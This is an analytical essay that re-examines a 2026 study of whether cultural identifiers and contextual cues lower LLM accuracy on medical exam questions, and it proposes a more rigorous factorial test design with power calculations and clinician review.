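| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5.2 | MedGemma-4B | MedGemma-27B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97 | 139 | 81 | 108 | 139 |
| Neutral control | 91 | 136 | 79 | 109 | 141 |
| Indigenous: identifier | 90 | 135 | 77 | 102 | 138 |
| Indigenous: context | 90 | 134 | 79 | 106 | 139 |
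| Indigenous: both | 88 | 131 | 74 | 100 | 131 |
| Muslim: identifier | 93 | 135 | 78 | 105 | 142 |
| Muslim: context | 91 | 136 | 81 | 105 | 141 |
| Muslim: both | 87 | 128 | 76 | 104 | 130 |
| Southeast Asian: identifier | 87 | 137 | 79 | 106 | 142 |
| Southeast Asian: context | 95 | 138 | 80 | 108 | 141 |
| Southeast Asian: both | 86 | 130 | 75 | 106 | 130 |

DeepSeek-R1 shows the pattern most clearly. It answered 138 to 142 questions correctly in every version with one cue or none, and 130 or 131 in every version with both. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern less clearly. For all three groups, all five models did worse with both cues than on the original or the neutral control.

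If the neutral control is the starting point for each effect, the formula for the interaction effect is

interaction = (both − neutral) − (identifier only − neutral) − (context only − neutral)

which simplifies to

interaction = both − identifier only − context only + neutral

GPT-5.2's accuracy, averaged over the three groups, was 86.44% with both cues, 90.44% with only the identifier and 90.67% with only the context. Its accuracy on the neutral control was also 90.67%. The interaction is 86.44 − 90.44 − 90.67 + 90.67 = −4.00 points, so the two cues together lowered accuracy by 4 points more than the sum of their separate effects.

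The next table gives each letter-only change from the neutral control in percentage points, followed by the interaction in both answer styles.

| Model | Identifier only | Context only | Both | Interaction | Interaction, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | -0.7 | +0.7 | -2.7 | -2.7 | -2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | -0.2 | 0.0 | -4.2 | -4.0 | -3.9 |
| MedGemma-4B | -0.7 | +0.7 | -2.7 | -2.7 | -1.1 |
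| MedGemma-27B | -3.1 | -1.8 | -3.8 | +1.1 | -0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | -0.2 | -0.4 | -7.1 | -6.4 | -5.9 |

These figures come from the results for each group because some of the paper's printed averages are off by up to 0.7 points. For example, the printed average effect of context on GPT-5.2 is +0.33 points, but the three results behind it average exactly zero.

DeepSeek-R1's results in the two answer styles may not independently confirm each other. After the researchers dropped three questions, its number of correct answers fell by two or three in each of the eleven versions, as one would expect if both sets of results contained the same answers. The other models' counts moved up and down between the two styles, which is consistent with separate runs.

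### Identifiers compared with context

The accuracy figures barely support the conclusion that identifiers matter more than context. With letter-only answers, the five models together got 1,646 of 2,250 questions right with an identifier and 1,664 right with a contextual cue, a gap of 0.8 percentage points. With explanations, the gap was 16 answers out of 2,205, and MedGemma-27B accounts for all of it. The other four models together gave 1,365 correct answers with either type of cue.

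Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri also argue that, in most models, the identifier alone lowers accuracy about as much as both cues do. That is roughly true of MedGemma-27B, which lost 2.4 points from its original letter-only score with the identifier alone and 3.1 with both. It isn't true of GPT-5.2, which lost 2.2 points with the identifier and 6.2 with both, or of DeepSeek-R1, which gained 1.1 points with the identifier and lost 5.8 with both.

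Even a clear advantage for identifiers would be hard to interpret, because they were probably stronger signals than the contexts. A more distinctive context could have reversed the result.

### What the significance tests can support

Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri report that accuracy differed significantly across the cultural versions for every model, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴. The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the edits had no effect. They used Cochran's Q, a test of whether accuracy differs across several versions of the same questions:

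Q = (k − 1) × [k × Σxⱼ² − (Σxⱼ)²] ÷ Σuᵢ(k − uᵢ)

Here k is the number of versions, xⱼ is the number of correct answers in version j, and uᵢ is the number of versions in which the model answered question i correctly. The numerator is larger when the versions' scores differ more. Only questions that the model got right in some versions and wrong in others add to the denominator.

The totals alone set a ceiling on Q. Suppose that the test compares GPT-5.2's original score with its three identifier scores, which were 139, 135, 135 and 137. The top line is 3 × (4 × 74,540 − 546²), or 132. The bottom line is smallest when the errors overlap as much as possible:

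- GPT-5.2 misses the same 11 questions in all four versions, which add nothing.
- It misses two more in all three identifier versions, and each adds 3.
- It misses another two in the two lowest-scoring versions, and each adds 4.

The denominator is therefore at least 14, so Q is at most 132 ÷ 14, or about 9.4. With four versions, a Q of 9.4 gives a p-value of about 0.02, and less overlap would make the p-value larger.

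The published figure is also impossible for the other comparisons of this kind. DeepSeek-R1's results for both cues, tested against the neutral control, allow the largest Q of any model, but even that Q gives a p-value no lower than about one in a million. A test comparing the five models with one another would easily give a value below 10⁻¹⁴, because their original scores range from 54% to 93%. The researchers may have run such a test by mistake, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

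McNemar's test, which Testoni and Calixto used for their labels, suits a comparison of two versions better. The published figures for answers with explanations are detailed enough to reconstruct how many answers went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. For DeepSeek-R1 and the Indigenous version with both cues, the steps are:

1. DeepSeek-R1 answered 136 of the 147 original questions correctly.
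2. The harmful flip rate was 8.82%, so 12 of those 136 answers became wrong and 124 stayed right.
3. It answered 129 questions correctly in the altered version, so 5 originally wrong answers must have become right.

If the cues had no effect, each of these 17 changes would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would then happen about 14% of the time by chance, so the drop is not statistically significant. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recommends this exact form of the test when a model answers each version only once.

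The same steps work for every model and group. Each cell gives the number of answers that the two cues together changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, with the p-value in brackets.

| Model | Indigenous | Muslim | Southeast Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 and 16 (0.86) | 16 and 13 (0.71) | 16 and 15 (1.00) |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 and 4 (0.27) | 8 and 2 (0.11) | 5 and 4 (1.00) |
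| MedGemma-4B | 13 and 5 (0.10) | 11 and 8 (0.65) | 12 and 3 (0.04) |
| MedGemma-27B | 11 and 8 (0.65) | 8 and 8 (1.00) | 7 and 9 (0.80) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 and 5 (0.14) | 10 and 2 (0.04) | 12 and 4 (0.08) |

Two of the fifteen p-values are below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about one. Neither would remain significant after correction for the number of tests.

The researchers estimated confidence intervals by resampling the questions 2,000 times. They describe DeepSeek-R1's decline in the Indigenous version as statistically reliable because, they say, its interval excludes zero, but the interval in their chart runs from −9.5 to +0.7 points, which includes zero. For DeepSeek-R1, only the intervals for the Muslim and Southeast Asian versions exclude zero.

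Testing each group separately may hide an effect common to all three. Across the groups, the two cues changed 34 of DeepSeek-R1's answers from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right. This gives a McNemar statistic of (34 − 11)² ÷ 45, or 11.8, far above the usual threshold of 3.84. But the three groups use the same 147 questions, so the changes are not independent. If the same questions changed in every group, the data would hold only a third as much information, and the statistic would be about 3.9. The true strength of the evidence lies between these two values.

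| Model | Spoiled | Repaired | Statistic if changes are independent | Statistic if they fully overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34 | 11 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| MedGemma-4B | 36 | 16 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22 | 10 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 44 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 26 | 25 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The evidence that both cues together lower accuracy is therefore fairly good for DeepSeek-R1, suggestive for MedGemma-4B and GPT-5.2, and absent for the other two models. These tests compare the versions with both cues to the originals. Testing whether the cues interact would require each model's answers to individual questions in all four versions, not just the totals.

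### Changed answers and a control that changed nothing

These are the flip rates and harmful flip rates for answers with explanations, in percent, averaged over the three groups:

| Model | Flips: neutral | Flips: identifier | Flips: context | Flips: both | Harmful: neutral | Harmful: identifier | Harmful: context | Harmful: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 31.3 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 11.7 | 17.2 |
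| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.0 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 13.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.0 | 8.2 | 8.6 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 10.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 8.3 |

Identifiers and context again have similar effects, and together they change more answers than either does alone. In GPT-5.2, the harmful flip rate is more than five times as high with both cues as with only one. The flip rates, harmful flip rates and accuracies are consistent in every version, which suggests that the researchers calculated all three from the same answers.

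Llama-3.1-8B changed 31% of its answers when both cues were present, but it spoiled 50 answers and repaired 44, so its accuracy barely moved. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why flip rates are hard to interpret. They call the rate at which a model changes its answer to an unchanged prompt the instability floor. For a decision with two outcomes,

expected flip rate = average floor of the two versions + (change in probability)²

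Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and a cultural cue lowers this to 30%. The floors, which are the flip rates expected from rerunning the same prompt, are 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% and 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%, with an average of 45%. The cue adds only 0.1², or one percentage point, so the expected flip rate is 46%. An unstable model can therefore lose accuracy with little change in its flip rate. Counting separately the answers that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right is more useful because it records the direction of each change.

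The direction of a change also matters for treatment decisions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) covers 5,400 comparisons between medical questions with and without a demographic phrase at the start. MedGemma had the lowest average rate of change among the models tested, but of its 68 changes that could be classified by direction, 47 were towards more aggressive care. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri did not classify changes by direction, so their results can't show whether cultural cues make models recommend more treatment or less.

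The zeros in the neutral columns are strange. When the models gave explanations, adding the neutral sentence did not change any of the 147 answers in four of the five models. These four included Llama-3.1-8B, which changed about a quarter of its answers when the researchers added any one cultural cue. When Llama-3.1-8B answered with only a letter, the same neutral sentence lowered its score from 97 to 91, so at least six answers must have changed.

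Six models tested by Bellibatlu and colleagues changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their decisions when given the same prompt again. Even at the lowest rate, one model would have only about a 2% chance of changing no answers across 147 questions, and the chance that four models would all change none is less than one in a million. With random sampling turned off, three of the four models that the team ran on local hardware repeated their answers exactly, but their prompts were identical, and adding a neutral sentence makes the prompt different.

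Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri think the zeros show that their neutral control works well. A simpler possibility is that a program compared the original answers with themselves for those four models. If so, the explanation style has a working neutral control only for DeepSeek-R1, and the other interaction figures for that style use the original questions as their baseline.

### Explanations that mention culture

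The models' explanations seem to offer the strongest evidence for the role of identifiers. GPT-5.2, used as a judge, flagged explanations that referred to the patient's identity or to region-specific context. For every model, more than half of the flagged explanations ended in a wrong answer. In four of the five models, identifiers also produced more flagged errors than contextual cues did.

That comparison favours identifiers. An explanation that begins "This Muslim man" refers to identity, so the judge can flag it even if the rest of the reasoning is purely medical. A mention of a family wedding gives the judge much less to notice. A fairer comparison is the share of flagged explanations that came with wrong answers. This share was about the same for identifiers and context in GPT-5.2 (51% and 54%) and Llama-3.1-8B (67% and 68%), but higher with identifiers in the other three models.

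The validation of the judge, GPT-5.2, is also weaker than it appears. Two people labelled 50 explanations and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that people can apply the rule consistently, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-5.2 applied it as they would.

DeepSeek-R1's figures for this analysis conflict with its accuracy. For the identifier-only versions, the next table shows the flagged explanations alongside two numbers from the other results: all wrong answers, and answers that were right in the original but became wrong.

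| Model | Flagged explanations | Flagged with a wrong answer | All wrong answers | Newly wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63 | 42 | 149 | 35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35 | 18 | 36 | 4 |
| MedGemma-4B | 62 | 42 | 186 | 15 |
| MedGemma-27B | 75 | 47 | 116 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 331 | 193 | 28 | 8 |

DeepSeek-R1 can't have given 193 wrong answers with culture-related explanations if it gave only 28 wrong answers in total. The counts also conflict when the questions include context (75 flagged errors but 29 wrong answers) or both cues (210 flagged errors but 56 wrong answers). The program may have counted several passages from each of the model's long explanations, or misread its final answers. Either way, these numbers are unusable and can't support the paper's claim that DeepSeek-R1 relies most on the patient's profile.

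The other models' figures are possible, but they don't show that cultural reasoning caused the errors. GPT-5.2 gave 18 wrong answers with flagged explanations in the identifier-only versions. If the two analyses cover the same 147 questions, only four of its wrong answers in those versions were new, so at least 14 of the 18 were on questions it had already missed without any cultural text. By the same reasoning, at least 27 of MedGemma-4B's 42 flagged errors and 29 of MedGemma-27B's 47 were on questions the model had already missed.

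Question difficulty probably explains much of this. In a textbook case, a model can name the disease and cite the decisive symptoms. When it can't identify the disease from the symptoms, it may use other details in the text, including the patient's background. Its explanation then mentions culture and its answer is wrong, but the answer would have been wrong anyway.

With both cues, the overlap no longer rules out a causal role for stereotypes. GPT-5.2 gave 24 wrong answers with flagged explanations, and 22 of its wrong answers in those versions were new, so most of the flagged errors could be new. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri read flagged cases and found unsupported claims that a disease is more common in a group, and assumptions about diet or lifestyle that displaced more important symptoms. Stereotypes therefore caused or accompanied some errors, but the researchers do not report how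 many of the cases they read followed this pattern.

### Other reasons the combined versions might fail

The combined versions change the text in two places, while the neutral control adds one sentence. Let s be the effect of any edit, a and b the effects of the identifier and the context, and i their true interaction. Compared with the original, the changes are then

- neutral: s
- identifier only: s + a
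- context only: s + b
- both: 2s + a + b + i

Putting these into the interaction formula gives i + s. If an edit costs two points, the formula gives −2 even when the two cues don't interact. Replacing the neutral control with the original question removes the extra s and leaves i. On the other hand, if two edits disrupt a model no more than one does, the neutral control is the right starting point. The two calculations give these results for letter-only answers:

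| Model | Interaction, starting from the neutral control | Interaction, starting from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | -2.7 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | -4.0 | -2.0 |
| MedGemma-4B | -2.7 | -1.3 |
| MedGemma-27B | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | -6.4 | -7.8 |

DeepSeek-R1's interaction is large either way, but GPT-5.2's shrinks by half and Llama-3.1-8B's changes sign. This calculation also assumes that the neutral sentence is as disruptive as a cultural edit. That is doubtful because the neutral sentence always comes at the start of the question, where a model can easily ignore it, while the cultural edits rewrite parts of the clinical story. Yang and colleagues also tested a fixed, irrelevant sentence as a control, but prefer their matched paraphrases.

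Rewriting a question can also change medically relevant details. In the chest pain example, the context edit adds a gathering but also removes the bar, which could hint at alcohol or drugs. The Muslim context-only version adds a heavy meal, which could point to a stomach problem. In the Indigenous combined version, but not the identifier-only version, the patient's community is "remote", and a model might infer that he has had little access to care. These differences also mean that the combined version is not simply the sum of the two single edits, although the interaction formula assumes it is.

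The whole effect could come from edits that damaged only a few questions. DeepSeek-R1's interaction amounts to 29 answers out of 450, or about ten in each group of 150. A clinician checked that the added text did not change the correct answer, but the text could still hide a clue needed to find it.

When answering with only a letter, MedGemma-27B got just three fewer questions right out of 450 with both cues than with the identifier alone. This is some evidence that damage to the texts is not the full explanation. If the combined texts had lost important clues, the model's score should have dropped more, unless it was already getting those questions wrong.

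The interaction may also be real. Describing the patient as Southeast Asian could give an ordinary detail, such as a family wedding, a cultural meaning, and that detail could make the patient's background seem relevant to the illness. A model that treats unusual details as clues might disregard one but connect two to the diagnosis when they relate to the same subject. This would explain why DeepSeek-R1 was affected by the two cues together but not by either one alone.

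Other researchers could test these explanations with the edited questions that Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri released. If different models fail on the same few combined texts, and doctors who haven't seen the originals fail on them too, the rewriting probably caused the errors. If doctors answer them easily, it becomes more likely that the models are reacting to the cultural cues.

### The nearest comparisons

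Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri posted their paper in January 2026, and nobody seems to have published a replication on newer models. Related experiments can check parts of the result.

The label-only experiment by Testoni and Calixto used almost 16 times as many MedQA questions as this one. The "Muslim" label lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B by 1.3 points and that of GPT-5.1, the predecessor of GPT-5.2, by 0.6 points. Losses of that size are consistent with the small effects of identifiers in this experiment, where they would amount to only one or two answers in 150, far too few to detect.

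Young and Matthews found no significant difference with either names or explicit labels, although they had expected names to reveal a bias that models suppress when the label is explicit. In the first part of their study, they used two names for each group so that the effect of a single name would not be mistaken for a group effect. The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. Across models and settings, the share of answers that gave the same white male patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%.

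*Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) supports the view that explicit labels matter more, at least for gender. In its experiment on ADHD-C, the combined form of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, 93% of the gendered responses were associated with women when the prompts used explicit gender cues. With indirect cues, 61% were, almost exactly the share in the comparison clinical data. Vedula and colleagues found the opposite pattern outside medicine.

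Because these results conflict, it is unlikely that either labels or indirect cues are always more harmful. None of the four studies reports a version that adds a situational detail to a group label, so they cannot confirm or refute the interaction in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2.

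## How to design a test that separates the two

A better test can vary labels and situational details separately, as Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri did, and correct the faults in their design. Most of the corrections take only careful writing. Two take a lot more work, because the test needs several times as many questions and several clinicians have to read them.

### Two edits in every version

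The original versions with both cues had two edits, while the neutral control had one. The tester can remove this difference by making two edits in every version, one in the opening description and one in the sentence about when the symptoms began. An edit that doesn't add a cultural cue adds neutral words of similar length, such as "local" instead of "Muslim" or "town hall" instead of "mosque".

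Let s again be the effect of one edit, a and b the effects of the identifier and the context, and i their interaction. Compared with the original question, accuracy now changes by

- neutral: 2s
- identifier only: 2s + a
- context only: 2s + b
- both: 2s + a + b + i

The effect of editing cancels out, so the interaction formula gives exactly i.

A neutral version can show that a Muslim label lowers accuracy, but not whether a Christian label would too. To find out, the test needs a majority label and an equally specific majority setting, such as Sunday mass to compare with evening prayer. The two settings should differ only in religion, which rules out pairs such as a bar and a mosque. Testoni and Calixto included majority labels, but no medical experiment seems to have used a majority setting in this way.

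### A Muslim patient at a church wedding

If the Muslim patient is always at a mosque and the Christian patient always at a church, a drop in accuracy when a case includes both the label and the setting could come from two signs of Islam reinforcing each other or from any two mentions of religion. Mismatched versions, such as a Muslim patient at a friend's church wedding, can distinguish between these explanations. A wedding is more plausible than a Muslim waiting for mass to begin, because people of every faith go to their friends' weddings.

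In the appendicitis vignette, the pain could begin while the man is waiting for a wedding to start. He is still waiting, so the sentence doesn't suggest a meal. Three labels and three buildings give nine versions:

| Opening words | Wedding at the town hall | Wedding at the church | Wedding at the mosque |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 34-year-old local man | Neutral control | Majority context only | Minority context only |
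| A 34-year-old Christian man | Majority label only | Majority label and context | Mismatched |
| A 34-year-old Muslim man | Minority label only | Mismatched | Minority label and context |

Different causes would lower accuracy in different parts of the grid:

| Versions in which accuracy falls | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| All three with the word "Muslim" | The label |
| All three at the mosque | The context |
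| Only the Muslim man at the mosque | Two cues for Islam reinforcing each other |
| The Muslim man at the mosque and the Christian man at the church | Two cues for the same religion, whichever it is |
| All four with two religious cues | Repeated mentions of religion |
| Only the two mismatched versions | The unexpected combination |

Real results would probably mix several of these patterns. In *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2026) found that models that read images lost much of their accuracy when a picture mixed cues from different cultures. The models' attention had shifted towards the distracting cue. A medical test therefore needs both mismatches, a Muslim at a church and a Christian at a mosque. If only the first lowers accuracy, the unexpected combination alone is a poor explanation.

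### Asking the model to guess the patient's background

Many of the contextual cues in the original experiment, such as a family wedding, barely suggested the intended group. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri checked that the added sentences varied and found an average similarity in meaning of about 0.31, where 1 means identical. But varied sentences can still all be weak cues.

To measure a cue's strength, the tester can show the model the context-only version and ask for the patient's likely religion, with "unknown" as an option. The tester should ask this in a separate conversation, because asking it just before the diagnosis would draw attention to religion. The tester can then pick church and mosque settings from which the model identifies the religion about equally often, and discard any from which it never does.

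The test should also ask the model to guess the patient's background in the neutral version. When Tonneau and colleagues gave prompts without any racial cue, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B guessed that nearly every user was White, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". If a model treats every patient as Christian by default, the label "Christian" adds little information to the prompt, while a minority label adds more. Comparing the effects of the two labels is then less fair than it looks.

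These guesses can help explain the models' answers. Tonneau and colleagues ran a regression on whether a model recommended seeing a doctor, using both the race the prompt was meant to signal and the race the model guessed. Llama-3.1-8B was about 5 percentage points more likely to recommend a visit when it guessed that the user was Black rather than White, while the intended race made no significant difference. For GPT-5.2, neither the guessed nor the intended race made a significant difference. A similar regression on the medical vignettes could compare a model's answers when it recognized the mosque as a sign of Islam with its answers when it did not.

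### Questions whose answer should change

A model that ignored culture completely would get full marks on a test in which culture never matters. The test therefore also needs items for which the right answer does depend on a cultural detail, such as the earlier case of a man with diabetes who takes insulin and faints in the late afternoon. The writer has to balance the other symptoms so that low blood sugar is the best answer only if he hasn't eaten. Four versions of the case would then separate several kinds of failure:

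| Added detail | Best answer |
|---|---|
| A neutral detail | Another cause |
| He is Muslim | Another cause |
| He has fasted since dawn for Ramadan | Low blood sugar |
| He has eaten nothing since dawn because the hospital kept postponing a scan | Low blood sugar |

If a model misses the answer in both fasting versions, the error probably comes from a gap in medical knowledge. If it misses only the Ramadan version, it has failed to connect the custom with its physical effect. If it chooses low blood sugar when the word "Muslim" is the only hint of fasting, it has treated the label as proof that the patient was fasting. Items about national guidelines could use the same format as the imaging cases by Bazerbachi and colleagues, as long as each item states where the hospital is.

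The results need two separate scores, one for staying consistent and one for adapting. If the answer should stay the same on 90% of the items, a model that ignores culture but otherwise makes no mistakes would score 90% overall while failing every item that calls for adaptation.

### Who checks the vignettes

Only one clinician checked the original variants. A reviewer who knows the answer and the purpose of an edit can easily overlook a clue that points to a different answer. It would be better for at least three clinicians to answer the questions without seeing the answer key or knowing which words the tester added. Each should see only one version of any vignette, because remembering one version would influence how they read the next.

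Suppose each reviewer misses one flawed vignette in five. If their mistakes were independent, three reviewers would all miss only one flawed vignette in 125. But people with the same training tend to miss the same things, which is one reason to recruit reviewers with different backgrounds.

Some reviewers should come from the communities in the test. They can judge whether a phrase sounds natural and whether a setting suggests their group. They may also notice medical implications that outsiders miss. For instance, Muslim prayer involves bowing and kneeling, so one of those movements may have brought on pain that begins during prayer, but wouldn't explain pain that began beforehand.

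A language model can do some of the early sorting. Pfohl and colleagues used one to rewrite questions for different patients, then to check whether each patient could plausibly exist and whether both versions asked about the same medical condition. The second check is too lenient for this test, because two patients can have the same condition and still need different treatment.

### Several wordings and repeated runs

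An effect measured with one sentence may be specific to that sentence's wording. To guard against this, Weeber and colleagues prepared five variations of each cue and collected three answers to every prompt. The tester can divide the questions among the wordings. With five mosque sentences and 1,000 questions, each sentence can appear in 200 questions, which requires the same number of texts as using a single sentence throughout.

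Adding a different kind of cue is more informative than adding more phrasings of the same cue. Tonneau and colleagues used three barely overlapping lists of first names, and the resulting changes in the models' answers correlated at about 0.99. Changes caused by earlier conversations correlated with those from other kinds of cue at only about 0.7. A test of how models treat Muslim patients might therefore mention prayer, food and dress as well as mosques. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue separately, because an average can hide effects that point in opposite directions. They also found that a prompt's reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of task and model, so the church and mosque sentences should be equally easy to read.

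Adding questions cannot make up for using too few wordings. Suppose the true effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. A test with one wording then has a standard error of at least 1.5 points, however many questions it includes. Using five wordings reduces that minimum to 1.5 ÷ √5, or about 0.7 points.

Repeated runs deal with the randomness in a model's answers. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for analysing model tests, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. For a comparison of two versions of the same questions, the effect of repetition is roughly

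variance of the average change = (V + N ÷ K) ÷ n

Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of runs. V measures how much the true effect of the cue differs between questions, and N is the random variation in the two answers. If the cue has a similar effect on every question, V is small, and five runs reduce the variance by nearly four-fifths. If it greatly lowers accuracy on a few questions and doesn't affect the rest, V is large and repetition helps much less.

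Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the model's temperature (the randomness in its choice of words) to zero to avoid repeated runs. At zero, a model always gives its most likely answer. If a cultural cue lowers the chance of the right answer from 90% to 60%, the model still gives that answer every time, and the test misses the change. When a model replies with only a letter, Miller suggests using the probability it assigns to the correct one, which removes the random variation without repeated runs, though not every company makes these probabilities available.

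The tester should also check that the method works. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, and includes changes that the method should detect. In a medical test, the tester could run the neutral version twice and remove the decisive symptom from some vignettes. Accuracy should stay about the same in the repeated run and fall sharply without the symptom. Such checks might have explained why the neutral sentence in the original experiment changed none of the explained answers in four of the five models.

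### How many questions the test needs

The required number of questions depends on the size of the drop and on how often the model's answers change between right and wrong. The usual formula for paired comparisons, which Zarathu's *mcnemar 2 sided* gives as computer code with a reference to Connor (1987), is

n = (1.96 × √p + 0.84 × √(p − d²))² ÷ d²

Here d is the drop in accuracy that the test should detect, and p is the share of questions that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The number 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%. The number 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a drop of size d. To detect a drop of 3 points when correctness changes on 10% of the questions, the calculation is

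n = (1.96 × √0.10 + 0.84 × √(0.10 − 0.0009))² ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 870

The next table gives the number of questions for other cases, rounded up to the nearest five.

| Drop to detect | p = 5% | p = 10% | p = 12% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 2,350 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 435 | 870 | 1,045 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 155 | 315 | 375 | 625 |

The original experiment provides realistic values of p. When the questions included both cues and the models explained their answers, correctness changed on about 7% of questions in GPT-5.2, 10% in DeepSeek-R1, 12% in the two MedGemma models and 21% in Llama-3.1-8B. With 147 questions, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 7 points in DeepSeek-R1 or 11 points in Llama-3.1-8B, but most of the drops the experiment reported were smaller than that.

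Detecting an interaction takes more questions than detecting a simple drop because it involves four versions instead of two. The interaction is the effect of the label at the mosque minus its effect at the town hall. If the random changes in the two comparisons are unrelated, the variance doubles, and the tester can replace p with 2p. Detecting an interaction of 3 points when p is 10% therefore takes about 1,740 questions, more than the 1,273 in the English MedQA test set. Testoni and Calixto took 2,364 from the wider collection, so enough questions exist, but a model is more likely to have seen some of them in training. Repeated runs can reduce the number of questions needed if most of the changes are random.

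Clinical review is probably the largest cost. Even 870 questions, each in nine versions, make 7,830 texts. If three clinicians read each text for two minutes, they need 783 hours in total. A tester with less money could drop the majority versions for some questions or study a single religion. Cutting the number of questions would also save time, but might leave too few to detect the effect being tested.

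### Analysing the answers together

All nine versions of a vignette share the same medical difficulty, so their answers are not independent evidence. Miller measured this effect on 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The true standard error was 1.88 times the one calculated by treating all 2,500 answers as independent, so the answers gave about as much information as 700 independent ones.

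A mixed-effects regression can account for this by estimating the effects of the cues while allowing for differences between questions and between wordings. For the four versions that involve only the minority cues, it has the form

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × identifier + β₂ × context + β₃ × identifier × context + question + wording

The identifier and context variables each equal 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it isn't, so β₃ measures their interaction. The last two terms are random effects, so the regression treats these questions and wordings as samples from a much larger set that the tester could have used. The regression should also let the effect of a cue vary from question to question. Otherwise, a cue that lowers accuracy on a few vignettes could be mistaken for one that harms medical reasoning in general.

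This interaction is measured in odds, so it can differ from the interaction in percentage points. Suppose that accuracy is 90% in the neutral version and 80% with either cue alone. Each cue then lowers the odds of a correct answer from 9 to 4. If adding the second cue lowers the odds by the same factor again, they fall to about 1.8, and accuracy falls to 64%. The regression would show no interaction, but adding the two 10-point drops would give an accuracy of 70%, so the interaction is −6 percentage points. The tester should choose one measure before seeing the results. Percentage points are easier to connect to the number of patients who would receive a wrong answer.

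The tester should also report, separately for each version, how many responses contain no readable answer. If one label made a model ramble or refuse more often, counting those responses as wrong would make the model seem less medically accurate. Testoni and Calixto counted a response as wrong if their program could not find a letter in it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the program found a letter in at least half of the ten runs for only 91% of questions, though they saw no significant difference between versions in how often this happened.

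### The same person in different scenes

Researchers have built a similar test with images, because an editing program can change the background and leave the person almost untouched. For the dataset described in *Cultural counterfactuals*, researchers at the technology company Thoughtworks generated 7,200 pictures of people of different races, ages and genders. They then used an image-editing model to place these people in real photographs of places such as homes and houses of worship.

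| Type of context | Scenes for each person | Sets | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 6 | 5,163 | 30,978 |
| Nationality | 8 | 2,669 | 21,352 |
| Income | 3 | 2,499 | 7,497 |

The researchers checked that the background in each of the dataset's images was still recognizable, because the person sometimes hid the part of the scene that identified it. A program removed the person from the finished image, and a second model had to identify the context from what was left. Removing the person also kept the second model from guessing a religion from someone's face. The researchers regenerated images that failed and eventually kept more than 98% of the data. A weaker model may not recognize the same scenes, so they separately tested whether each of five models could identify the contexts. All five were worse at recognizing income than religion or nationality.

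One measure compares a model's answer for a scene with its average answer for the same person. If a model suggests a salary of $48,000 for a woman beside a mosque and $50,000 on average across her six religious scenes, the mosque answer is $2,000 below her average. Averaging these differences over thousands of people shows whether the model consistently suggests lower pay beside a mosque. Across more than nine million answers, scenes affected suggested salaries and rents, but the effect of a given scene varied between models.

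Thoughtworks goes too far in attributing such a gap to the mosque alone. A photograph of a mosque may also suggest a country, a climate or a poorer neighbourhood, so the scenes don't meet the condition of information equivalence. Using many photographs of each type evens out some of these differences, but not those that most pictures of mosques share.

The original dataset has no version that states the person's religion in words. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, come closer to comparing labels with context. They asked models to judge the moral and political values of people in such images, then compared the variation between scenes with human surveys. The patterns depended mainly on the prompt text for nationality, but strongly on the image for religion and income. Neither study involves medicine, but the result is a reason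 to analyse religion and nationality separately in a medical test.

### Testing a remedy

The same grid can test whether a remedy works with contextual cues as well as labels. *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to avoid bias can still show implicit stereotypes.

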